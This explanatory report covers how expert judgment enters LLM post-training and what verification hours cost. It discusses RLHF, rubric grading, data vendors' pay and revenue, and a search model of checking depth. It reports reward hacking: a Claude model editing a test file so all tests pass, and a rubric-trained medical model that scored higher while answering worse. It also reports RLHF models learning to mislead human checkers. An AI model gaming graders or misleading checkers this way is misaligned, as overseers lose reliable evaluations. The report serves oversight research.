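# Paying for Expert Verification Hours in Frontier Post-Training

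## How expert judgment enters post-training

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text from an enormous body of writing. They then train it further, on far less material, to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out work. This later training, called *post-training*, uses demonstrations of good answers, preferences between answers, and rewards, which are numerical scores for the model's own attempts. All of these require someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Almost any careful reader can judge the answer to an everyday request, but judging one about a drug dose or a merger agreement takes a physician or a lawyer, whom the developer pays by the hour.

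Developers often find experts through *data vendors*, companies that recruit specialists and sell their work. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) names Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake among the firms that recruit for AI laboratories. It also describes science PhDs writing questions, answers and grading criteria for models to train on.

### One clinical question, step by step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released RaR-Medicine, a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. His pH is 7.05, his bicarbonate is 5 mEq/L, and his base deficit (a measure of how much base the blood lacks) is 40 mEq/L. The reference answer multiplies 40 by 65 by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq because rapid overcorrection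 has its own risks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the clearest outline of how a developer could train a model to answer this question well. It describes the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. In the first step, a person writes a demonstration, which is the answer the model should give (here 150 mEq, with the reasoning), and training makes the model more likely to produce text like it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it screened for judgment about sensitive and harmful content, not for professional expertise. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 prompts.

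The next step is preference comparison, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. One answer might recommend the full 780 mEq straight away, another 150, and another no figure at all. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded up to 36 pairwise comparisons. This step used 33,000 prompts. Each recorded judgment on an output, such as correct, incorrect or preferred, is called a *label*.

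The developer then trains a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's, so the reward model gradually learns to predict what the rankers would have chosen.

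The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward answers that score well. The 31,000 prompts at this stage had no human labels, so human judgment reached the model only through the reward model, which was trained to imitate contractors who had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

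### Tasks, rollouts and graders

Much current post-training does not use a learned reward model. Instead, the model is trained on *tasks*, each of which pairs a problem with a means of grading the result. A *rollout* is one attempt by the model at a task, and the *grader* is the program or AI model that scores rollouts automatically. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI, at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks, and heard of 64 or 128 rollouts per task. The common algorithms learn from differences between attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task that every rollout passes or every rollout fails.

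There are too many rollouts for a physician to read one by one, so the physician's judgment has to go into the grader instead. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, so one pass over 20,000 prompts produces 320,000 answers. At an illustrative ten minutes per answer, a physician would need more than 53,000 hours to read them all.

An AI model grades answers to the bicarbonate question using a seven-item *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring outputs. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq over four hours earn five points each, and explaining why only a partial correction is safe earns four. Smaller items cover the working, the patient's data and the reading of the base deficit, and an answer loses a point if it fails to mention the danger of overcorrection. In the simplest scheme, the model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is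 the weighted total of the criteria met divided by the maximum of 22, the sum of the positive items. A hypothetical answer that does all the arithmetic and warns about overcorrection but recommends 400 mEq would miss only the dosing item. It would score 17 of 22 points, or 0.77, even though no physician following the reference answer would accept its advice.

An AI model wrote that rubric from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on different rubrics and scored the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria. Models trained with physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for AI-written rubrics based on a reference answer and 32.0% for AI-written rubrics without one. Training only on expert answers as demonstrations produced a score of 20.4%. The top two scores are close enough to call a tie, so in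 this experiment access to a reference answer mattered more than whether a physician or an AI wrote the rubric.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well by exploiting a fault in the grading instead of doing the task. Patel and AJ give a coding example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the test file so that every test passed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a less blatant medical example, in which researchers trained a small open model on medical rubrics that add up points. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When prompted with "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was about not burying the referral in verbose text.

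The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because an AI judge, rather than a clinician, applied those criteria. The direction looks reliable, since two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. The paper attributes the drop to adding up points across criteria, which lets easy points for routine advice make up for getting the one decision that matters wrong. Grouping the same criteria so that each group counted only when all its items were met recovered about a third of the loss. A physician can therefore write thirty sound criteria and still produce a grader that rewards bad medicine, unless someone also checks what the grader rewards.

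### Why code needs fewer expert hours per rollout

A programmer who writes a set of tests has written a grader. A computer can run the tests on any number of rollouts, and nobody disputes the results. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is formally a rubric with one criterion. The practical difference is how the criterion is checked. A program checks code, whereas an AI model judges whether the bicarbonate answer contains "a clear recommendation", and a physician has to check some of those judgments before anyone can trust the rest. A rubric for legal advice would have the same weakness.

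Physicians do not always agree on such verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had pairs of physicians judge independently whether a model's response met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments (κ = 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No automatic grader can match both physicians when they disagree, so a group centred on physician co-authors had to settle the disputes in a further round. The paired judgments and the further round both took expert time that a unit test does not require.

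The advantage of code has limits. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some make better engineering trade-offs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, similarly notes that checking the final result of a problem with a known answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, and that some developers now add rubrics to that check. Rubrics written by experts can also be hard to satisfy. On the 75 tasks of *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the strongest frontier model met every criterion only 40.4% of the time.

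### What counts as a verification hour

A *verification hour* is an hour that a qualified person spends determining whether an output, answer or grading rule is correct. Specialists also do plenty of other paid work in post-training.

| Paid work | In the bicarbonate case | Verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the task | Composing the patient's history and blood values | No |
| Writing the reference answer | Working out the dose and the reasons for it | Mostly no |
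| Writing the rubric | Deciding that the safe dose is worth five points | No |
| Comparing outputs | Ranking several model answers | Only if the ranker establishes what is correct |
| Checking an output in depth | Recomputing the dose, looking up the guideline | Yes |
| Checking another expert's work | Looking for mistakes in the question, answer and rubric | Yes |

Public figures on pay and vendor revenue combine all six with the vendor's recruiting and management, and even careful project logs rarely separate them. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports 919 hours of work by 20 clinicians, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. The rubrics were for evaluating a note-taking system, not for training, but the labour is of the same kind. A clinician read the transcript and the patient's record, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked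 the best and the worst, and wrote criteria. The team accepted a rubric only if an AI scorer put the clinician's best note above the worst one in all three runs, and only about half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. The 919 hours include reading, ranking, writing and a review of the scores, and the number spent on verification is unknown.

Comparisons are hard to classify as verification, because an expert can prefer one document to another without establishing that its figures are right. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts ranked finished work such as slide decks and spreadsheets, from tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. Each comparison took over an hour, which experts spent partly on finding errors and partly on weighing structure, style and format.

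Experts also check each other's work. Each GDPval task went through five human reviews on average. In *ProMedical* (2026), a medical training project with ten licensed physicians, a third, senior physician decided whenever annotators disagreed about which answer was better. If the model never succeeds at a task, task builders also have a second expert attempt it without seeing the answer, to find out whether it is possible. Barber and Denain's interviewees call this a blind solve.

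Hisada and colleagues give the most detailed account. Two physicians who had not worked on a case read every criterion in it, without knowing whether an AI model or a colleague had written each one. Both approved 955 of 1,020 criteria, and at least one of them flagged the other 65. The published agreement rate of 93.7% comes to 956 criteria, so the two gave the same verdict on only about one of the 65. For the others, one physician objected and the other approved the criterion or rated it differently.

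### Flaws at a glance, flaws that take hours, flaws for a few

The value of a verification hour depends on how hard the flaw is to spot. Some flaws are obvious, and any attentive reader with a calculator will notice if an answer gives no dose or calculates 40 × 65 × 0.3 as 680.

Other flaws take hours or tools to find, and the bicarbonate question probably contains a small one. Normal blood holds about 24 mEq/L of bicarbonate. This patient has 5, so a base deficit of 40 is hard to reconcile with his other values. The standard formula gives about 23, which would reduce the 780 mEq to roughly 450. The recommendation of 150 mEq would still hold, but the rubric awards three points for working that arrives at 780, and a model that noticed the inconsistency could lose them. A clinician who reads blood gases every day might see the flaw in seconds, but most other readers would need the formula and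 a reason to use it. The same kind of flaw can take far longer to find in software. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) notes that reviewing a large codebase is costly and requires substantial expertise.

Only a few specialists can find certain flaws, however many hours other people spend looking. Hisada and colleagues describe a criterion about cough syrup that would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product, because its ingredients differ from those of the foreign one. A good physician outside Japan could easily miss the error. An answer about a rare inherited disorder, for example, might read well to every general physician but contain an error that only the even smaller group who treat the disorder would notice.

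Research on such cases is called *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems when reliable human judgment is costly or unavailable. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on unavailable judgment and want supervision that stays reliable after models surpass people at most of the relevant skills. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses on costly judgment, since people could eventually understand most individual actions of an AI system but do not have time to do so for every one.

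Bowman and colleagues propose to study the problem through *sandwiching*, an experimental design from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without any expert help. For example, non-clinicians might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or medical literature. In a first trial on multiple-choice questions, people working with an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points. The questions had known answers, so the trial needed no experts. In the full design, experts judge at the end of each round whether the non-experts succeeded, and the researchers treat the experts' evaluation as the upper bound on how good the supervision can be.

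## What an hour of expert work costs

When an AI developer wants a nephrologist to check an answer, it often pays a data vendor, which then pays the nephrologist. An hour of expert work therefore has two prices, what the vendor charges and the lower amount the expert receives. Job listings and newspapers give the expert's pay, but vendors don't advertise what they charge. An outsider has to estimate that charge from the expert's pay and the share of the bill that reaches the expert.

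### The vendors and their revenue

More is public about Mercor, a San Francisco company, than about most of its rivals. Its three founders started it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. They moved into training data after AI developers kept asking for specialists, according to ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

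The same day, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put its revenue at a run rate of $3 billion in a post reproduced in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, and Mercor had brought in $250 million in its latest month. Because the company is growing so fast, its actual sales over a past period are much lower than the run rate implies. Gross revenue, which is everything customers paid before Mercor paid its contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

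Mercor kept growing after a security breach in March, although Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely after the breach. According to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, and Mercor described the effects on customer and contractor data as "very limited".

Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross annualized revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and has passed $1 billion in revenue without venture capital, according to a Fast Company article that the Swedish business site Dagens PS summarises. The Surge figure is undated.

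Recent coverage of Scale AI and Turing gives their valuations, which are a poor guide to how many hours a company sells. NDTV reports that Scale was valued at around $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) cites PitchBook's valuation of $2.2 billion for Turing. Labelbox, an older data-labelling company, recruits specialists through its subsidiary Alignerr, and the public information about Alignerr is mostly about its pay.

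Newer competitors are also entering the market. LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace for AI work since the spring, with pay of up to $150 an hour, Dagens PS reports. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

### Advertised rates

Advertised pay in this market runs from $10 to $1,000 an hour. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills,'* found the $10 rate among Mercor's postings, for bilingual experts. Many headline figures are ceilings, the most a recruiter offers for one narrow kind of expert. The highest figures in the table below come from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Several others come from Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal article from the start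 of the year, and the lowest comes from Mercor's listing *Bilingual Spanish Evaluator*.

| Expert wanted | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Partners at venture capital firms | up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |
| Investment bankers, management consultants (Surge AI) | $300–500 | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry experts (Mercor) | up to $350 | Al Bayan |
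| Dermatologists (Mercor) | up to $250 | Mint |
| Physicians in general (Mercor) | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Chemists with advanced degrees (Alignerr) | up to $200 | Al Bayan |
| Finance specialists (Mercor) | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers in general (Mercor) | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets (Mercor) | up to $150 | Mint |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
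| Video editors (Mercor) | up to $45 | Mint |
| Bilingual Spanish evaluators (Mercor) | $12–37 | Mercor |

Pay for lawyers shows how misleading a maximum rate can be. The $400 rate is for civil rights attorneys, while Mercor's general range for lawyers goes up to $150. Luca Sessini, an Italian lawyer, told Fast Company that his legal assignments start at around $80. A developer that budgeted $400 for every hour of legal work could buy about five times as many hours at Sessini's starting rate.

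Averages that include non-specialists are lower still. Dagens PS reports that Mercor compiled data from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed and calculated that AI trainers earn $31 an hour on average. In that data, simple tasks paid $12 to $25 an hour, and work for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance paid $75 to $200.

### Why Mercor's average keeps changing

Mercor has given at least five averages for its contractors' hourly pay. Angelo reported that Mercor claimed $86 an hour on its website in January 2026. An undated Mercor page lists "more than $95". Al Bayan reported about $105 later in 2026. Dagens PS found $111 on Mercor's page for experts and, in the same article, cited Foody's statement to Fast Company that the average was around $125.

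Part of the spread is timing, since the figures rose through the year and web pages are updated at different times. The rest may come from what Mercor is averaging, which none of these sources defines. Al Bayan describes its figure as the average pay in Mercor's jobs. An average over job listings gives a psychiatry post with three people the same weight as a general project with a thousand, while an average over hours worked gives the larger project far more. The figures may or may not include bonuses. All five come from a company trying to attract contractors.

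Average hourly pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose Mercor had only two kinds of work, general tasks at $50 an hour and specialist tasks at $150. The average would be $86 if specialists did 36% of the hours and $111 if they did 61%. A shift toward specialists could therefore account for the whole increase since January, even if pay on particular projects was falling.

### From the expert's pay to the buyer's price

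Outlook Business reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives the same range in its profile *Mercor*, but it may rely on the same reporting, so it adds little confidence. The price the buyer pays per hour is the average hourly pay divided by the contractors' share of the bill. Pay of $111 an hour therefore implies a price between about $159 (111/0.70) and $185 (111/0.60).

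| Stated average pay | Buyer's price if contractors get 70% | Buyer's price if contractors get 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $86 | $123 | $143 |
| $95 | $136 | $158 |
| $105 | $150 | $175 |
| $111 | $159 | $185 |
| $125 | $179 | $208 |

A reasonable *working price* for an average expert hour is $170, a round number near the middle of the $111 row. About $111 of it goes to the expert. The other $59 has to cover recruiting, project management, software, about 400 full-time staff and the vendor's profit. Using Foody's $125 for the expert's pay instead would raise every cost calculated from the working price by about 13%.

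The working price is an average across experts whose rates differ widely. If experts receive 65% of what the buyer pays, a physician would cost the buyer from about $169 an hour at the bottom of Mercor's range to about $385 at the top. A civil rights attorney at the highest advertised rate would cost around $615. These figures assume that the vendor takes the same percentage of every contract, which may well be wrong, because a vendor could accept a thinner margin on a famous specialist to win a larger project.

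The published totals allow a rough check of the 60–70% share. In July, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day on an annual run rate of $2 billion, according to Outlook Business. That run rate is about $5.5 million per calendar day, and $4 million is 73% of that, slightly above the reported range. If "a day" means a working day, the share falls to 52%. The reported range lies between these two results, so the totals are consistent with it but don't narrow it.

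### How many hours Mercor sells

At $111 an hour, the same payout of $4 million a day implies about 36,000 hours of work daily. Over 365 days that comes to 13 million hours, or some 6,600 full-time work years of 2,000 hours each. Counting only working days gives roughly 4,700 work years.

Mercor has grown since July. At the working price, its autumn run rate of $3 billion would pay for 17.6 million hours a year, equivalent to 8,800 people working full time. Adding nearly $1 billion for Handshake and at least $1 billion for Surge at the same price would raise the total to about 29 million hours, or close to 15,000 work years, but the three companies probably charge different prices. Surge has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, many of whom presumably do general work at much lower rates, so its revenue may pay for more hours in total than this estimate assumes but fewer hours of expert work.

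Verification is only part of each of these totals, and no vendor publishes the split. If, purely for illustration, a quarter of Mercor's July hours went to verification, that would be 9,000 hours a day across all its customers.

Nearly every account of Mercor's workforce includes the number 30,000, but its meaning varies. In Angelo's article it is the number of contractors hired during 2025, and in Sacra's profile it is the number active in a given week. Foody told Fast Company that the network has more than 100,000 people. Dividing 36,000 hours a day among 30,000 weekly contractors gives about eight hours a week each, or about two and a half if the hours are divided among the full network.

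An average of eight hours a week is surprisingly low, given that Mercor's listings commonly ask for 20 or more. At 20 hours each, about 12,600 people could do all the work. Angelo reports that some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, so an average of eight suggests that many others log very little. Some of them have other jobs and want only a few hours, while others, judging by contractors' accounts, are waiting for a project to start.

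### Working conditions

The ifeng article describes Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who liked her first Mercor project. She wrote prompts and ideal answers, then listed the criteria a good answer should meet. Managers paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it some days later. A later project paid $8 an hour less for nearly identical work, and in the same amount of time she also had to find prompts the model would fail. A screenwriter on another project was told for five weeks that work was about to begin. Almost every worker interviewed said that, over time, requirements got harder, time limits got shorter and pay fell.

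A retail specialist in the article saw the time allowed for one task drop from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Her hourly rate is not public, but at the average of $111, her pay for the task would have fallen from $888 to about $389. Shorter time limits can cut what a contractor earns per task even when the advertised hourly rate stays the same.

Some contractors work unpaid when a task takes longer than its time limit. Chris, a television writer, used a program called Insightful, which timed him to the second and monitored everything he did on the computer. He began to switch it off while reading instructions so that he would look faster, and when he ran over the limit he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. If someone logs three and a half hours at $111 an hour but works five, the real rate is $78 an hour. The figure of 36,000 hours a day covers only paid hours,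 so the number actually worked is probably higher.

Complaints about other vendors and about hiring are similar. Dagens PS describes recurring Reddit posts about unpaid tests and interviews that don't lead to work. It also mentions a Trustpilot reviewer who was accused of cheating, which the reviewer denies, and lost access to an account with $3,000 of work unpaid. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* took its title from a contractor's complaint and reported objections to intrusive surveillance at Mercor. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker at a Scale AI subsidiary who started on $15 an hour, a few cents above the UK minimum wage at the time.

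The companies told the ifeng article's reporter that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from cheating by using AI to do the work. A Mercor spokeswoman made a similar case in the article that Mint carried, adding that many experts see it as their responsibility to put their knowledge into the models. Mercor is also open about the lack of job security. It states in *Medical Expert*, a listing for physicians, that projects can be "extended, shortened, or concluded early".

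The interviews behind these stories are not a random sample, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Arshom Foroutan, a physician who joined Mercor about a year before Fast Company spoke to him, said its hourly pay matched his pay as a doctor and that full-time work there would double his income. Still, the complaints about shrinking time limits come from people on different projects and agree in detail, so they are hard to blame on a few bad managers.

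Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?* says Scale AI faces a suit in California over wage theft, among other allegations. Five contractors have sued Mercor over the alleged exposure of personal data in the March breach, according to Sacra. Mercor hires its physicians as independent contractors, and US minimum-wage and overtime law generally covers only employees. A contractor claiming unpaid hours may therefore first have to persuade a court that the vendor misclassified the job. Such a ruling would require the vendor to pay for overtime and off-the-clock work, and the buyer would probably bear some of that cost.

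### What a rate reveals about the expert

An expert's hourly rate mostly reflects what they could earn elsewhere. A vendor has to offer a physician close to a physician's pay, as Foroutan's account suggests, whereas an underemployed screenwriter will take much less. Location matters for the same reason. Finland's public broadcaster Yle found a company promising Swedish-speaking data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3, according to Dagens PS.

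Scarcity also raises pay. Condensed matter physicists don't generally earn more than software engineers, yet recruiters offer them $170 an hour and engineers $120, presumably because there are so few of them. Foody claims that demand for experts is well above what Mercor can supply. Urgency can also raise the rate, or at least add a bonus. The *Medical Expert* listing offered $130–150 an hour, with a further $30 for "top performers", for a six-week project starting immediately. That listing is about a year old, so its rates reflect an earlier market.

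None of this measures how good someone is at finding flaws. To qualify for that project, a physician needed a medical degree from a reputable school, at least two years of clinical practice in the United States and a 25-minute interview about background, experience and motivation. Those requirements keep out people who know no medicine, but they don't distinguish a doctor who notices one dosing error in three from one who notices nearly all of them, and both would start within the same $20 band. The bonus might reward the better checker, but Mercor did not define performance in the listing, and a manager under deadline could easily reward speed instead.

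A higher-paid expert can be less suited to a question than a lower-paid one. A dermatologist at Mercor's advertised maximum earns $250 an hour, while the physicians eligible for the $130–150 project included nephrologists and critical care specialists. The lower-paid nephrologist is the better choice for the bicarbonate question, with its doubtful base deficit, because nephrologists routinely work with acid–base disorders and dermatologists don't.

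## What an extra hour of checking finds

A nephrologist who spends an hour on the bicarbonate question may not notice the doubtful base deficit. The *depth of checking* is the probability that a check finds a flaw that is present. At a depth of 40%, checks miss six in ten flaws, however much the developer pays for each check.

### A simple model of search

Suppose a checker could recognise a certain flaw but has no idea where it is, and is equally likely to come across it in any minute of looking. Let τ (tau) be the mean search time, the average number of hours this checker needs to find a flaw of this kind. A short interval of Δ hours leaves a share 1 − Δ/τ of such flaws unfound, and the next interval leaves the same share of what remains. As the intervals shrink, the share still unfound after h hours approaches exp(−h/τ), so the depth of the check is

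1 − exp(−h/τ).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this formula to people checking AI drafts and traces it to the search theory Koopman published in 1946. Engineers still use the formula to plan searches by underwater robots (*Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem*, 2025). When applied to flaws in AI outputs, it is only an illustration, as are the two values of τ in this table.

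| Hours of checking | Cost at the working price | Flaws found if τ is 2 hours | Flaws found if τ is 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $170 | 39% | 5% |
| 2 | $340 | 63% | 10% |
| 4 | $680 | 86% | 18% |
| 8 | $1,360 | 98% | 33% |

Finding 90% of the flaws takes τ × ln 10 hours, or about 2.3τ. That is 4.6 hours (about $780) for the easier kind and 46 hours (about $7,800) for the harder kind.

Extra hours of checking lose value quickly for easy flaws and slowly for hard ones. A checker finds 39% of the two-hour flaws in the first hour and another 9% in the fourth. For the twenty-hour flaws, the figures are 5% and 4%. If both kinds are equally common, the next hour is more likely to turn up an easy flaw until about five hours in, and a hard one after that. A checker who stops when new flaws become rare will therefore tend to stop just as the easy ones run out.

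The yield also depends on how many answers are wrong. If one answer in ten contains a two-hour flaw, one-hour checks find a flaw in about one answer in 25, at about $4,300 per flaw. If the model improves until only one answer in a hundred contains such a flaw, each one costs about $43,000 to find.

Lijo works out how long a worker should check each output, assuming the worker knows the error rate and wants to minimise total time, including time lost later to missed flaws. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. As long as checking remains worthwhile, a tenfold fall in the error rate shortens it by 2.3τ per output, which is 4.6 hours for the two-hour flaws. Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below τ/(c − R), where c is the time lost to a missed flaw and R is the time it takes to repair one that the checker finds. With a search time τ of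 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and 600 minutes lost to each missed flaw, that threshold is about 0.85%.

Until the error rate reaches the threshold, a better model saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the share of outputs that go out with a flaw, because the worker checks less and this offsets the whole improvement.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The assumption that every minute of checking has the same chance of finding something is doubtful. A checker new to a merger agreement may find little until they understand its structure, and may find little again once they are tired. Lijo tried curves where the chance rises or falls during the check, and the logarithmic rule failed on both.

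Some flaws in real outputs are also harder to find than others, so early results overstate how much longer checks will find. Suppose half the flaws take two hours to find on average and half take twenty. One hour of checking finds 22% of them. A single curve fitted to that result would predict 92% after ten hours, but ten hours finds only 69%, because by then most of the remaining flaws are the hard ones. A developer that times its experts on short checks and extrapolates will underestimate what thorough checking costs.

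The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every flaw they see and never objects to a sound answer, but real experts often disagree about whether something is a flaw.

### Blind spots and second checkers

The most serious omission is the flaw that a checker can't see at any length. A physician who takes the patient's blood values as given can spend four hours recomputing 40 × 65 × 0.3 without ever questioning the 40. If b is the share of flaws in a checker's blind spot, the depth becomes

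(1 − b) × (1 − exp(−h/τ)).

With b at 20%, depth can never exceed 80%, so no budget buys the 90% that cost $780 in the simpler case.

Checkers are badly placed to estimate their own b. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), a paper on search theory, distinguishes a searcher's subjective chance of success, which depends on beliefs about where the target is, from the true chance. A physician who is sure that any mistake must be in the arithmetic, and has checked it three times, will be confident that there is no mistake left to find, but may have missed one elsewhere.

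A second physician with the same skills and blind spots would find the same share of flaws as one physician working twice as long. Two checks of h hours each leave exp(−h/τ) × exp(−h/τ) = exp(−2h/τ) of the visible flaws unfound, the same fraction one physician would leave after 2h hours, and flaws in the blind spot remain unfound either way. In practice, a second physician helps if the first was tired, but also has to spend paid time reading the case from the beginning.

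A checker with different expertise can do better. In the illustration below, every checker has a τ of two hours and a 20% blind spot, and the two different experts' blind spots overlap on only 5% of flaws.

| Arrangement | Total hours | Cost | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker, 4 hours | 4 | $680 | 69% |
| The same checker, 8 hours | 8 | $1,360 | 79% |
| Two checkers with the same skills, 4 hours each | 8 | $1,360 | 79% |
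| Two checkers with different expertise, 4 hours each | 8 | $1,360 | 90% |

The advantage depends on the second expert being reasonably quick. If that expert's search time were ten hours instead of two, the pair would find 77%, slightly less than the first checker would find alone in eight hours. On the bicarbonate question, a laboratory specialist who reads blood gases would probably be quick enough.

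For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist noted that only one reviewer, an AI, had questioned a contradiction in a paper's account of its encapsulation. Another credited a reviewer with spotting inconsistent definitions of events across time periods, which no other reviewer had raised. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they are what we would expect if reviewers miss partly different problems.

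### How long experts take and how often they agree

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al.) has unusually good data on how long checking takes, because monitoring software recorded the time. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. At the working price, that grading would cost about $309. Even if a model did these tasks instantly and perfectly, a professional who reviewed every result this way would finish them less than four times as fast as before.

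Even after nearly two hours of checking, the experts were not close to consensus. Patwardhan and colleagues defined agreement as one minus the difference between two experts' grades, where a grade was 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%, while experts who picked winners by tossing a coin would score 50%. OpenAI's automatic grader scored 65.7%, fairly close to the experts.

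OpenAI also showed other experts a set of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's work to be better. Some of this disagreement must be a matter of taste, since graders weighed style and format along with accuracy. Treating the missing 29% as the share of flaws that an expert overlooks would therefore be a mistake.

Graders on HealthBench answer a narrower question, whether a response meets a given physician-written criterion. Physicians still often disagree. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the average physician has a balanced F1 score of 0.65 when measured against colleagues on 60,896 physician labels. Coin tosses would score at most 0.5. F1 combines the share of real cases that a grader catches with the share of the grader's calls that are right. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) defines balanced F1 as the plain average of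 the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met".

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 0.71 on the same labels, above the average physician, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.62. The labels record physicians' judgments, so a grader that follows the common opinion will outscore a specialist who is right when most colleagues are wrong. GPT-4.1's score therefore doesn't show that it is a better doctor than the average physician. High agreement has the same weakness throughout this field, because two checkers that miss the same flaws will agree on them while both being wrong.

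Better tools can make a check shorter and deeper. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts grant when the person sued never responds. Across 204 cases, the assistant cut average review time by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The percentages imply that unaided reviewers took about 49 seconds and were right about 88% of the time. In the formula, the assistant shortened τ, and it may also have pointed reviewers to things they would otherwise not have checked. These were quick checks of paperwork against fixed requirements, so the gain may not carry over to work that takes an expert hours.

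### What happens when the time or the output changes

The formula treats τ as fixed for each kind of flaw, but training can raise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards.

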